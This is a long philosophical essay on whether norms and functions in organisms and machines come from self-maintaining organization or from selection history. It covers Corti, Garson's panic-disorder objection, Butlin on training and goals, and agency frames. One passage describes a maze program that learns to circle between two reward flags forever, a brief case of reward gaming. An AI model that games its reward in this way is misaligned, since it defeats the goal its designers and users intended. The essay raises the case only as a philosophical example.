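The first two statements are about causes, and their truth doesn't depend on an observer. Few people would accept the third. Yet the sun resembles the constraints in a cell, because it makes the water cycle possible without being changed by it.

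A defender will reply that rain does nothing to maintain the sun, whereas a cell maintains its pumps. Corti anticipates this and rewrites the argument for two constraints, A and B, that produce each other:

- A can exist only if B enables the process that produces A.
- B can exist only if A enables the process that produces B.
- Therefore, if either stopped, both would disappear.
- Therefore each of them ought to enable the production of the other.

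The first three lines describe closure fairly. Corti thinks that the fourth follows no better than the conclusion about the sun did. Each dependence in the pair is causal, so joining them in a loop gives a causal loop. He accepts that such loops make organisms special for description and explanation, but denies that they make organisms special with regard to norms. The word "internal" can obscure this, because it is easy to confuse a condition that arises inside a system with a norm that belongs to it.

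The case of the sun does not refute the argument about loops, because someone could grant that one-way dependence creates no norms and still insist that mutual dependence does. Corti can ask that person for an explanation but offers no counterexample. A hurricane can serve as one. It draws in moist air, the moisture condenses and releases heat, and the heat keeps the air flowing in. If the inflow stopped, the hurricane would end, and so would the process that causes the inflow. This meets the 2009 definition of closure, but it is hard to believe that the air ought to flow in.

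Defenders can exclude hurricanes by adopting the stricter 2015 definition, but they would then have to explain why several constraints that renew one another create a norm when a single self-sustaining pattern does not. Corti thinks the same missing explanation underlies Justin Garson's objection that the account would give functions even to parts of a panic attack.

Perhaps step 4 was not meant to follow logically. We explain why animals have hearts by citing what hearts do, and it may be reasonable to treat the effect that explains a part's existence as what the part ought to do. Some defenders of the selected effects theory, which explains functions through natural selection, reason this way. Corti replies that the explanations in both this theory and the organizational account cite only causes, so neither supports an "ought". If he is right, the organizational account is no worse off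 on this point than its main rival.

### What ceases to exist

Corti also considers whether the argument would work with a more specific meaning of "existence", either coming into being or continuing to exist. The argument then becomes that an enzyme ought to do its work because otherwise the cell would never produce it, or would not maintain it. Both reasons are still facts about causes. The same is true if the whole organism, rather than the enzyme, is what would cease to exist.

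A more abstract reading comes from Robert Rosen, who described closure as a timeless pattern of relations. "Would cease to exist" might then mean "would be inconceivable". For example, an enzyme might be conceivable as a constraint of the relevant kind only within a closed organization. Corti compares this to the word "wife", which applies to someone only in relation to a spouse. That dependence is a matter of definition and isn't specific to organisms. He adds that the reading is circular, because the theory's own definitions determine what is conceivable.

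Research on development suggests another reading of self-maintenance. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* uses the example of a tadpole, which breaks down its own gills and tail as it develops. If the tadpole's goal were to persist as it is, its body would be working against that goal. Cuciniello therefore reads self-maintenance as continuity, in which one way of staying alive leads into the next and no particular structure or function has to last. On this view, the goal itself changes as the animal grows.

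This describes animals that change form more accurately, and it removes the problem with the gills. It does not answer Corti, because the continuity is a causal process that links one stage to the next. It also makes the norm less definite. If no part or function has to last, almost any change could count as maintenance as long as the process goes on. An objectivist could no longer say that a machine ought to preserve its present design, only that something should continue from it.

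### Stipulating the norm

Corti leaves open whether organisms have norms. He suggests that defenders could stipulate the link between closure and norms rather than derive it, and justify the stipulation by what it helps to explain. He compares this to the use of theoretical definitions by Ruth Millikan, a leading defender of the selected effects theory. Chemists, for example, define water as H₂O because the definition explains how water behaves. They did not deduce it from facts about hydrogen and oxygen, and it does not report what the word meant to everyone who used it before.

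In biology, the stipulation would be that a part of a closed organization ought to perform its role in maintaining that organization. The stipulation is useful because it groups jammed pumps, blocked arteries and weak hearts together and directs research towards what has changed in each case. The argument would no longer contain a faulty step from causes to norms, because nobody would claim to have derived one from the other.

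How much stipulation weakens the objectivist's position depends on what makes one stipulation better than another. Corti asks what would ground the stipulation and how objective it would be. If the best explanation of a system is a matter of fact, then which norm belongs in that explanation may be one too. But if the best explanation depends on what a particular researcher wants to know, the norm also depends on the researcher.

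Water is a favourable example because chemists have no rival definition that works equally well. The floor-sweeping robot is a less clear case, because its trips to the charger fit both "it ought to stay charged" and "it ought to sweep for as long as possible". If the robot also replaced its own worn parts, the first stipulation would explain more than before. But an observer would still have to judge which stipulation explains the robot better, and the objectivist would need to show that there is a correct answer.

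### Is existence good for the thing that exists?

Another way to complete the argument is to add the premise that it is good for a living thing to go on existing. If so, its parts ought to do what keeps it in existence. Corti reports that Peter McLaughlin accepts such a premise, and cites Parisa Moosavi for the idea that it could help to justify norms. The premise also fits Jonas's view that an organism is concerned about its own existence.

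Corti thinks this may explain why the original argument seemed convincing. We tend to value living things more than lifeless ones, so we hear "otherwise it would die" as describing something bad. But constraint, dependence and closure are defined only in terms of causes. Anyone who wants the premise about value has to argue for it separately, and Corti warns that the premise threatens the aim of explaining norms in purely natural terms.

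A defender also has to say which systems the premise covers. If existence is good for every system with closure, then it is good for a hurricane, which has closure under the 2009 definition. If existence is good only for living things, then something about life other than closure must make it good.

An animal in incurable pain raises a different difficulty. A vet might judge that its life is no longer good for it, even though its organs are maintaining it well. Its heart still seems to be working properly, although this no longer does the animal any good. If the heart's norm came from the value of the animal's life, the heart would no longer be doing what it ought to do. So the norm does not seem to come from that value, at least not directly.

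An objectivist can still adopt the premise, since what is good for a thing may be a fact that nobody chose. But then facts about how a system maintains itself are no longer enough to establish its norms. An engineer could build a machine whose parts all renewed one another and still not know whether survival was good for the machine. Jonas's appeal to our own experience of being alive would help less with such a machine than with other animals, because the machine might have little in common with a living body.

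### Regulatory control

Bich's proposal to base purpose on control as well as self-production might seem to supply what closure lacks. He points out that a cell makes some of its proteins only some of the time, and converts glucose into its energy carrier, ATP, faster when ATP runs low. This requires what Bich calls regulatory control, in which some constraints adjust others in response to conditions inside or outside the system. For example, enzymes called kinases switch other enzymes on or off when certain signals are present. According to Bich, regulation is also responsible for the longer phases of an organism's life, such as feeding, rest and growth, in which some activities take priority over others.

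Bich uses this to distinguish having a goal from pursuing one. A system with closure has a goal because its activity helps to establish the conditions of its own existence. If it also has regulatory control, it pursues that goal by adjusting its activity to its current maintenance needs. The distinction also helps with cases that closure alone does not settle. Bich points out that the older account leaves unclear whether the rotating cells in a heated liquid have goals, and that if some ecosystems have closure, they would count as purposive too. Such an ecosystem might have a goal but lack the regulation that lets an organism actively pursue one.

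With regulation, a norm can also be a matter of degree. If a kinase starts ATP production when the cell already has plenty, the cell may survive, but in a clear sense the kinase has done the wrong thing, because the system had an alternative that would have maintained it better. This resembles what Di Paolo wanted from adaptivity. Barandiaran and Moreno likewise hold that adaptivity requires a regulatory subsystem that is partly independent of the rest of the organism.

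However, "wrong" here still means "worse for maintaining the cell". Corti can ask why the kinase ought to serve that end, and regulation itself cannot be the answer. Bich follows Jonas in holding that a feedback mechanism by itself only serves a purpose, which has to come from the organization that produces and maintains the mechanism. Barandiaran and Moreno also look for the origin of norms in basic metabolism and bring in regulation only to account for adaptivity. On both views, a regulated system gets its basic norm from self-production, where Corti located the gap.

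Bich writes that cells make decisions, evaluate alternatives and act on their needs, and this vocabulary can make the gap hard to notice. Corti had warned about phrases such as "the system must do something in order to exist", because they come from talk about people, who act on intentions and can get things wrong. The word "decides" adds no norm if it only means that one molecule changes the activity of another according to conditions, and the theory has to explain any meaning beyond that.

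An objectivist who follows Bich can better explain how organisms pursue their goals, but has to deny that some candidate systems have norms of their own. On this view, if a robot managed its battery well but made none of its own parts, its control system would only serve a goal that came from outside the robot.

### A different kind of cause

Cuciniello defends the organizational account on more general grounds. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* mentions Corti's critique in a note without answering it there, but its main thesis bears on his complaint that mutual dependence is "only causal". Kant assumed that science recognises only one kind of cause, the kind that moves matter. Cuciniello follows Rosen in reviving Aristotle's view that there are several. The parts of a closed organization are ordinary causes because they produce one another. The organization they produce also determines whether and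 how each part keeps working, and Cuciniello regards this as a final cause, the purpose for which something happens. If that is correct, a process can be entirely causal and still have a purpose.

This reply weakens one part of Corti's case. He quickly concludes that the loop contains no norm because every link in it is causal, and someone who believes in final causes would reject that inference. But the organizational account was supposed to show that a closed loop amounts to a purpose, and calling the loop a final cause assumes this. Corti also points out that the step from purpose to norm would need its own argument. An objectivist who gives this reply must therefore defend a broader theory of causation as well as the original claim, and the broader theory is at least as controversial.

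### A standard without a reason to act

A more modest reply gives up part of the conclusion, holding that a norm can be just a standard of success. "Ought" often suggests that someone has a reason to do something, or that others may blame them if they don't, but nobody needs to believe this about a pump in a cell membrane. A player who loses the queen for nothing has played badly by the standards of chess, but that gives them no reason to play differently if they are trying to let a child win. Corti allows for a similarly modest view of purpose in organisms. He suggests that if talk of an organism's inner purpose can be translated without loss into talk of causes, it may have only slight implications for norms.

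This reply removes some of the mystery, but it does not by itself answer Corti's objection, because he was already asking about correctness, not about reasons or blame. It also allows norms for almost anything. We can assess the sun by how much rain it causes, and whether it meets that standard is a matter of fact. We can assess a bacterium by how long it lives, how much sugar it uses or how quickly it dies. An objectivist has to explain why the first of these standards belongs to the bacterium and the others do not.

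The best available explanation comes from step 3 of the original argument. The bacterium still exists because of what it does, so its survival explains why there is anything to assess. Using up sugar helps explain this only by contributing to survival, and dying quickly doesn't help explain it at all. The sun also differs from the bacterium, because causing rain does not help keep the sun in existence. This difference between standards is real and does not come from anyone's preferences.

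If a norm is only a standard picked out in this way, the 2009 argument largely succeeds. Corti could still object that its defenders get the norm only by definition. They could agree, and reply that the definition marks a difference that existed before anyone drew it. That seems a better position for an objectivist than claiming to derive an "ought" from causes alone.

The position has two drawbacks. The norm applies to every system that counts as self-maintaining, so a defender who keeps the looser definition of closure has to accept that a flame fails when it goes out. The norm also has no authority over anyone. Some philosophers argue that every agent is bound by certain norms simply because it acts, but that claim needs premises about action that a self-maintenance norm does not supply. If an engineer switched off a machine that rebuilt its own parts, the machine would have failed by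 a standard that the engineer never wrote, but this would not give the engineer a reason to leave it running or the machine a reason to resist.

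## Present organization or selection history

On the organizational account, a jammed pump in a cell fails by a standard that the cell's present organization sets. But many things sustain themselves, including some unwanted ones. In *Against Organizational Functions*, Garson (2017) argues that the account gives functions to too many of them, and he defends a theory on which functions come from past selection. The disagreement matters for machines because a newly built robot that repaired itself would have no history of selection, whereas a trained network has something like one but does nothing to maintain itself.

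### A loop that nobody wants

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that a thing has the function of doing F if it is there because it does F. Christopher Boorse replied in 1976 with the example of a laboratory hose that springs a leak. The escaping gas knocks out every scientist who tries to seal the hose, so the leak is still there because it knocks out scientists, but that is not its function. Boorse also mentioned obesity, which can make people less active and so help to keep them obese.

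According to Garson, organizational theorists keep Wright's idea and add conditions to exclude such cases. On his summary, a part has a function if what it does helps that same part persist, or helps parts of its kind multiply in later generations. For example, the heart circulates blood, which feeds the body's cells, including the heart's own. Some versions of the account are based on a part's past contributions, some on its contributions to its own future, and some on a timeless pattern of dependence. He thinks they all face the same counterexample.

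The counterexample is panic disorder, a tendency to have recurring panic attacks. According to a theory that the psychologist David Clark developed in the 1980s, it sustains itself roughly as follows:

1. A person notices an unusual sensation, such as light-headedness in a yoga posture.
2. They take it as a sign of disaster, perhaps a heart attack.
3. Fear makes them watch for further sensations, and the fear builds into a panic attack.
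4. Afterwards they worry about having another attack and stay alert to their body, so they notice unusual sensations more often.
5. They also avoid the posture that set off the attack, so they never learn that it is harmless.

Panic attacks maintain the alertness and false beliefs that bring on more attacks. If this cycle were enough to give the alertness a function, that function would be to help cause panic attacks, and a person who stopped checking their pulse would be malfunctioning. But clinicians almost universally describe panic disorder as involving dysfunction.

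### Attempts to exclude panic disorder

In an early version of the organizational account, Gerhard Schlosser (1998) held that a system's states have functions only if the system is complex enough to reproduce them in different ways as circumstances change. The mimic octopus can imitate a flatfish, a lionfish or a sea snake, whereas a leaking hose can only emit gas. Garson replies that panic disorder also has more than one way of perpetuating itself, because alertness and avoidance are separate mechanisms. Panic disorder does seem to have some of the flexibility that Schlosser required, since someone who cannot avoid a frightening situation can still become more alert. It may have less than the octopus, which chooses a disguise to suit the occasion, because alertness and avoidance may often operate together.

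Mossio and colleagues instead require the parts of a system to contribute in different ways. Panic disorder meets this condition too, since the alertness leads to misreadings, the false beliefs lead to avoidance, and the attacks reinforce both. A defender could reply that only contributions to the whole organism count, and panic attacks rarely help anyone survive. Garson objects that defenders would then have to give up the aim of a general theory, which some of them apply even to ecosystems.

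That objection is hasty, because Montévil and Mossio's rule, which attributes closure to the largest closed set, applies to any kind of system. A panic loop lies inside a person, so by that rule it has no closure of its own. However, the rule could exclude too much. If some ecosystems have closure, a bacterium in one might be only part of a larger closed set, and so have no norms of its own. The same problem would arise for a self-repairing robot in a self-repairing factory.

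Peter McLaughlin's version requires that the part's activity benefit the system. A leak doesn't benefit a hose, because nothing is good or bad for a hose. McLaughlin took this restriction from Mark Bedau, who discussed clay crystals that copy themselves with variations, some more successfully than others. Bedau denied that the crystals have functions, because nothing can benefit or harm them. Garson complains that McLaughlin never explains in any detail what it takes for things to be good or bad for a system. He suspects that a careful explanation would bring values into a theory meant to avoid them.

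Garson accepts that parts of a tumour have functions, so harm to the patient cannot be his reason for denying functions to the parts of panic disorder. He points out that tumour cells compete, and that those that evade the immune system multiply. A tumour can become resistant to treatment in this way. If panic disorder adapted to new therapies in the same way, he would be inclined to say that its parts had functions too.

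A defender of the organizational account could also accept the counterexample. Anya Plutynski, in *Four Ways of Going Right*, argues that aspects of a mental illness can be functional in one sense while the illness is dysfunctional in another. Clinicians who call panic disorder a dysfunction may mean that it is bad for the person, and alertness could still have a function within the loop. But then two standards apply to the same behaviour, one from the body and one from the loop. Corti would say that neither is a norm, since he thinks causal loops alone never produce one. An objectivist who disagrees has to explain why the body's standard is the person's own and the loop's is not.

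### Closure as a modelling tool

Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, thinks that people who raise counterexamples of this kind misunderstand the theory. Such cases would be a serious problem for a definition, which is supposed to fit every case, but he interprets closure of constraints as a general model that scientists adapt to particular systems, and he judges it by how well it guides research. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that a model cannot maximize generality, realism and precision all at once. On this interpretation, covering some odd cases is a normal result of a model's generality.

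Maël Montévil, the cancer researcher Ana Soto and their colleagues, for example, modelled breast cells growing in a three-dimensional mesh of fibres. The cells act on one another both directly and by rearranging the fibres. The researchers can add or remove constraints to find out what each one contributes. They also have to choose which process to study, and that choice determines what they treat as a constraint.

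This defence keeps the theory useful in biology but weakens it as a source of norms. A therapist might model panic disorder as a self-maintaining system to find the easiest link to break, while a physiologist might model the whole body as one. Both models could be accurate and useful. If the system with norms is whichever one a good model treats as closed, the alertness has a function in the therapist's model but not in the physiologist's.

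Artiga (2011), in *Re-Organizing Organizational Accounts of Function*, argues that if a part's function is its contribution to a system, functions will depend on the observer unless there is an objective way to choose the system. Organizational theorists introduced self-maintenance to provide one. If the choice of system depends on the purpose of a model, their account loses this objectivity.

An objectivist can accept that closure is a model and still hold that cells really do renew themselves, because a simplified model can describe something real. The researchers do not decide, for example, whether removing a constraint changes how the tissue grows. Rider also recognises that the theory's defenders want to describe the actual causal structure of living things. But to attribute a goal to a robot, an objectivist, unlike a modeller, would need a fact about which closed system the robot is.

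### Functions from past selection

The selected effects theory is the main objectivist rival to the organizational account. It holds that a trait's function is the effect for which it was selected in the past. Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan arrived at it independently in the early 1980s. Artiga and Martínez, in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, state the common core of such historical theories roughly as follows:

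A trait has the function of producing an effect if and only if the organism has the trait partly because the trait contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors by producing that effect.

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, and the noise presumably made no difference, so the function of the heart is to pump. This also answers Searle's example of a heart valued for its thumping, because what people value doesn't change what happened to our ancestors. A heart too diseased to pump still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on its history, not its present condition. The leak has no function, because it did not descend from earlier leaks that were selected for knocking out scientists.

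Garson defends a broader version that does not require reproduction. On this version, outlasting alternatives because of some activity can create a function, just as leaving more copies can. Brain cells, for example, mostly do not reproduce, but some last longer than others because of what they do. Babies try different cries and keep the ones that bring a parent. One objection is that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, yet nobody thinks that hardness has the function of preventing erosion. The broader version therefore requires the competition to take place within a population, so which things have functions depends partly on what counts as a population.

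Christensen and Bickhard object that the selected effects theory puts natural selection in the place of a designer and treats an organism as if it followed a plan, like a watch. They think this leaves the organism's organization unexplained, since selection can only work on organisms that already function well enough to live and breed.

They also argue that the theory is circular. On this theory, a mutation spreads because it is useful to its bearer, but "useful" already means good in some way, so a norm exists before selection has produced any. A defender can reply that "useful" here means only that the mutation raises the number of surviving offspring, which is a causal matter. This reply removes the circularity, but selection then starts from causes alone, and the defender still has to explain how a history of selection creates a norm.

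Christensen and Bickhard also object that the selection-history theory provides no way to rank failures by how bad they are for the animal. A failed heart and slightly short sight both count as departures from what selection favoured, and the theory can't treat one as worse than the other. Adding that selection was stronger on hearts than on eyesight wouldn't solve this, because the strength of selection reflects how much good sight mattered to the animal's ancestors. A short-sighted animal with plenty of food and helpful companions may hardly suffer at all.

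Unlike a designer, selection has no aims, so the selected effects theory can easily explain how a bacterium has functions that nobody chose. But it cannot derive those functions from the bacterium's own activity, because they depend on what happened to earlier bacteria.

### A duplicate with no history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a tree in a swamp and turning it, by chance, into an exact physical copy of him. This "Swampman" has a heart that pumps blood, but he has no ancestors. On the selected effects theory, his heart therefore has no function. If a valve failed, he might die, but nothing in him would have malfunctioned. On the organizational account, his organs have functions because they maintain one another.

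A doctor would surely call the valve faulty, which favours the organizational account. Millikan nevertheless accepts that such a double's organs have no functions. Christensen and Bickhard conclude that functions, as she understands them, have no effects, because Davidson and his double, Swampman, are physically identical but only Davidson's organs have functions. Artiga and Martínez do not find this problem pressing, because a thing can have a function that it is unable to perform, like a kidney that is defective from birth. But this example answers only half of the objection, because it doesn't cover Swampman's heart, which has the ability without the function.

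Garson distrusts intuitions about swamp creatures because they are hypothetical, whereas panic disorder is real. This is a reasonable defense of a theory of animals, but it is less helpful for machines, because engineers can build a working system that has no predecessors. The first robot to rebuild its own parts would, like Swampman, have no selection history, though it would have a designer. The robot's self-maintenance could be a source of norms on the organizational account but not on the selected effects theory, under which any functions its parts had on the first day would have to come from its designer.

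On the broader version of the theory, Swampman would acquire functions as he learned. His brain would keep some connections and lose others because of what they did, and the ones it kept would have functions. The robot could likewise gain functions by trying several ways to repair itself and keeping those that worked.

### Is the organizational account historical too?

Artiga and Martínez deny that the organizational account is a real alternative to historical theories. They begin with traits that help only an animal's offspring, such as sperm. Defenders of the account explain the functions of these traits by treating parent and offspring as one larger self-maintaining system. But a particular animal's sperm may not yet have done anything for that system, so if it already has a function, this must be because earlier sperm kept the line going. A historical theory would give the same explanation.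 Hearts also keep the line going, because animals need them to live long enough to breed. Artiga and Martínez see no principled reason to treat hearts differently, so they conclude that the account is historical for both.

Malfunction raises a similar issue within one lifetime. On this account, a jammed pump is faulty even though it no longer contributes anything. That judgment must therefore depend on more than what the pump is doing now, most naturally on what it did earlier.

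Mossio and Saborido reply in *Functions, Organization and Etiology* that this misunderstands closure. They describe closure as a network of mutual dependencies considered apart from time, and deny that the relevant system is the lineage. That keeps ancestors out of the account, but it makes it harder to explain why the jammed pump counts as faulty. The pump is not part of the network now, so calling it faulty requires comparing the cell with its own past or with other cells of its type. The first comparison reintroduces history, and the second depends on how someone has defined the type.

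An objectivist may do best to accept that some history matters. The theories then differ over whose past counts. On the organizational account, it could be the system's own past, so Swampman's heart might need to beat for a few minutes before it could malfunction. On the selected effects theory, it is mainly the past of the system's ancestors, which Swampman will never have.

### Does training count as selection?

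The organizational account gives little reason to attribute norms to a trained network. What the network has learned is stored as numbers called weights, which determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Using the network does not renew the hardware that stores them. Artiga notes that people maintain artefacts from outside, so a looser version of the account could count a network and its engineers as one self-maintaining system, in which the network persists because it is useful to the engineers. But the leak also persists because of its effects on people, so this version would need a way to distinguish the network from the leak.

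The selected effects theory looks more promising, because training keeps what works. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, says that in both training and natural selection, something with changeable features receives inputs from an environment and produces outputs that affect that environment, and feedback determines which features last. He argues that training can therefore give functions to features of a network, but that only some kinds of training give the whole system a goal.

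AlexNet, a network from 2012, learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. For each training image, it assigned each category a probability, and the training procedure adjusted its weights to make the correct label more likely. This is supervised learning, in which the feedback specifies the right answer. Butlin holds that AlexNet has the function of classifying images but no goals. Its answer to one image does not affect which image comes next, so it cannot learn to choose an answer for its later effects.

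A reinforcement-learning program can learn to do this. In one common method, called Q-learning, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each action it corrects the estimate in proportion to this error:

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, and a′ is the action that currently looks best there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

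Suppose the maze program gets one point at the exit and nothing elsewhere. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose all estimates start at zero and the program corrects each one by half the error. When it first steps through the exit, the error is 1, so its estimate for that step rises to 0.5. On the next run, the move that brings it to the last square earns no points, but the best action there now has an estimated value of 0.5. The error is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the estimate for that earlier move rises to 0.225. Over many runs, the estimates rise for earlier and earlier moves, back to the first turn in the maze. The program then makes that turn because of where it leads, which Butlin takes to be the mark of a system with a goal.

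On Butlin's view, a program keeps its goals if engineers stop its training, because its actions still result from that training. But suppose they use supervised learning to train a second program to copy the first one's moves. The two programs behave in the same way, so someone watching them in the maze could not tell which had a goal. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, because nothing in its own training was sensitive to where a move would lead. He also accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first, but the copied program is a much more realistic example of how much his theory depends on history.

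Butlin admits that the analogy between learning and natural selection is imperfect. Natural selection works on a population whose members differ, whereas AlexNet's training adjusted a single network. The procedure calculated which small change to each weight would reduce the error, so a weight could take a new value because of its predicted effects, before that value had produced any. Reinforcement learning is closer to selection because the program tries actions and repeats those that are rewarded, much as a baby does with its cries. If functions require competition within a population, supervised training may not produce them unless the competing parts of one network count as a population.

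### Whose criterion is it?

If reinforcement learning does count as selection, the maze program's goal is a historical fact that does not depend on how anyone now describes the program. But the designer still wrote the rule that determined which actions the program kept, so a goal can be objective and still come from a designer's choice.

Animals also learn from reward. A bird that finds red pellets tasty, for example, will learn to peck at them. Butlin points out that every real form of learning comes from either natural selection or design. The bird finds the pellets tasty because of how its ancestors evolved, so nobody wrote its learning rule, whereas the maze program got its rule from a person who wanted the program to get out of the maze.

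Training can give a machine a goal that no designer intended. Suppose a designer wants a program to leave a maze and adds a point for every flag it touches, intending the flags to mark the way out, but the program learns to circle between two flags forever. *Artifacts and organisms* distinguishes theories on which a function is a selected effect from those on which it is the content of somebody's intention. The program is for leaving the maze if we go by the designer's intention, but its goal is to touch flags if we go by its training history. The designer's rule still determines that goal, and the machine's survival plays no part in it.

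### Evolution without a written score

A designer could also set up evolution without writing a rule that scores anything. Suppose a programmer loads a computer's memory with short programs that copy themselves, occasionally with errors. When the memory is full, the computer deletes programs at random to make room. Programs that copy themselves faster still become more common. If a variant spreads because its shorter list of instructions lets it copy faster, then on the selected effects theory the short list has the function of speeding up copying.

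| Process | What lasts or changes | What determines this | Where the standard comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Traits in a population | Number of surviving offspring | Nobody wrote one |
| Supervised training | A network's weights | Closeness to the correct answers | Designers wrote the rule and chose the examples |
| Reinforcement learning in the maze | Tendencies to act | Points | The designer wrote the rule |
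| Reward learning in a bird | Tendencies to act | Rewards such as taste | It evolved |
| Copying programs with no score | Programs in memory | Number of surviving copies | The designer set the conditions but no score |

Someone could reply that the programmer chose the standard indirectly. The programmer decided how copying works, how often errors occur and when the computer deletes a program, and different decisions would have favoured different programs. In the extreme case, a programmer who wanted lists sorted could make the computer delete every program that failed to sort one, which would be effectively the same as writing a score for sorting.

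When deletion is random, though, no line of code in the copying world sets what counts as success. Once programs copy themselves with errors in a limited space, the better copiers spread, regardless of what the programmer wanted. The designer of the maze program can change what counts as success by editing one line, and without that line the program would have nothing to learn from. In this respect the programmer of the copying world is more like a parent than like the maze program's designer. Copying with random deletion seems to be the clearest way for selection to give artificial systems functions that no designer chose.

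Selection could give the parts of evolving programs functions, but survival would not be the source of those functions. A program that protected itself from deletion for years but never copied itself would leave no descendants to inherit that ability. Selection favors self-maintenance only as far as it leads to more copies, in programs as in bacteria. Butlin's condition for goals is a further obstacle, because the programs evolve without learning anything during their own existence. Their parts could therefore have functions even if the programs had no goals.

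### A good of their own

Functions would matter more if they gave their owner a good of its own, so that things could go well or badly for it. A drought would be bad for Basl's corn, and a natural explanation is that selection shaped the plants' parts to do things that a drought prevents. But if selection is enough to give something a good of its own, and training counts as selection, then damage to AlexNet's weights would be bad for AlexNet.

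Someone who finds this too generous could follow Bedau and also require that things can be good or bad for the system. His clay crystals vary, copy themselves and compete, yet nothing is good or bad for them. Selection would then not be enough for the copying programs either. But Bedau's condition needs an explanation of why things can be good or bad for corn and not for crystals, and Garson could not find one in McLaughlin.

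The roots and leaves of a corn plant do what selection favoured, and by doing so they keep the plant alive. AlexNet's weights also do what training favoured, but labelling a picture correctly does nothing to keep AlexNet in existence. This difference does not depend on an observer, and it explains why a drought seems bad for the corn in a way that a wrong label does not seem bad for AlexNet. A theory could therefore require both that a trait was selected for and that it helps maintain the system. This would exclude AlexNet, which does not maintain itself, and panic disorder, which was not selected for. But it would also exclude Swampman and a self-repairing robot on its first day.

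## Whether an agent can be identified without a chosen frame

The organizational account and the selected effects theory both explain what a part is for by its role in a larger system, such as a cell, a corn plant or a robot. Neither can attribute a goal to that system unless there is a fact about which system it is. If someone has to decide whether the charger is part of the robot before anything counts as the robot's survival, that decision may also determine the robot's goals.

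Abel and colleagues call the full set of such decisions a reference frame. It consists of a boundary, a list of causal variables, and tests of whether the system pursues a goal and whether it adapts. They think a system is an agent only relative to a frame, and that the choice of frame is arbitrary. Their argument starts from an older definition of agency that was meant to require no such choice.

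### Three conditions for being an agent

In 2009 Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, set out three conditions that a system has to meet:

- Individuality: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings.
- Normativity: the system regulates this activity by norms of its own, so it can succeed or fail.

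They tried the conditions on these cases:

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No, the container holds it together | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No, the tremors follow no norm | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No, the mother does the warming | Yes | No |
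| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second condition is harder to define than it looks. A gliding bird is acting, though the wind supplies most of the energy. A diver and a person who has slipped off the same cliff fall in almost the same way, but only the diver acts. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define the asymmetry by what the system changes about its interaction with the environment:

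dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The system and the environment play the same role in the first two equations. In the third, which holds only for some interval T, the system's own state changes one of the conditions, p. For example, the diver's leg muscles change contact with solid ground into free fall, and gravity then pulls the diver down.

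The argument for individuality is that some agents must mark themselves off, because otherwise there would be an infinite regress of observers. A pen, a lamp and a table make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to mark it off in this way, the observer would be an agent too and would need another observer, and so on. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, accept this regress argument but separate it from the problem of how an action begins. They argue that a cause inside the system could solve the problem of how an action begins, but only if there is already a distinction between inside and outside.

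The regress shows at most that the individuality of some agents does not depend on observers. People might be individuals in their own right, while bacteria and robots are individuals only because people group their parts together. So Barandiaran and colleagues also need a positive test, and they offer one they call objective. A network of processes is an individual if each process depends on at least one other in the network, makes at least one other possible, and would run down if isolated from the rest. A plant depends on the sun, but the sun does not depend on the plant, so the sun is part of the plant's environment.

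This test resembles closure of constraints, with precariousness added. It can apply beyond metabolism, so a self-sustaining habit or pattern of brain activity might pass. Several such networks could overlap in one body. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still holds that self-maintaining systems far from equilibrium are the basis for a kind of causation specific to agents.

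### A choice behind every condition

Abel and colleagues adopt these conditions but count adaptivity separately, making four. They argue that applying any of the four requires first making a choice that the system does not determine.

An example from the physicist Niels Bohr illustrates the problem of drawing an agent's boundary. A person holding a stick can use it to feel the way or to push things, and the stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. A learning program raises the same problem, since its boundary could include its random number generator and every layer of its neural network, or only the last few layers. The choice matters mathematically because the best available way of behaving can change with the boundary.

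One example of the problem of locating an action's source is a wall that a wrecking ball knocks down. Someone could describe falling over as the wall's action, but it seems better to trace the action to the ball and its operator. A bird flapping its wings, by contrast, seems to be the source of its own movement. A formal method exists for finding agents in a causal model, but its result depends on which variables the modeller included. For example, if the model of the demolition omits the operator, the search for a source has to stop at the ball.

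For goals, Abel and colleagues give the examples of a broken thermostat and a reward that is always zero. Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour now commonly assume that the system acts as randomly as the evidence about it allows, but Abel and colleagues think this still leaves a choice, because the assumption itself has to be chosen.

Whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes count. A thermostat that turns the boiler on at 19 degrees and off at 21 is adaptive if any change in output is enough. It is not adaptive if only a change in its rule counts, because its rule stays the same. This example is weaker than the others because it may show only that "adaptive" has two meanings, with nothing left to choose once someone says which they mean.

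The 2009 paper has some of the same difficulties. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller often has to decide whether something is a condition that the system modulates or just another interacting variable. They also ask, without answering, whether tools belong to the agent that uses them, which is Bohr's question about the stick. Ideally, they write, someone could apply the definition almost automatically to a model with unlabelled variables to find the agent, its environment and its norms, but they do not claim to have reached that point.

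### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. Suppose a cleaning robot turns back towards its charger. From the physical stance, an engineer predicts this from the currents in its circuits. From the design stance, the engineer predicts it from knowing that somebody built the robot to return when its battery is low. From the intentional stance, anyone can predict it by supposing that the robot wants to recharge and believes the charger is in the corner.

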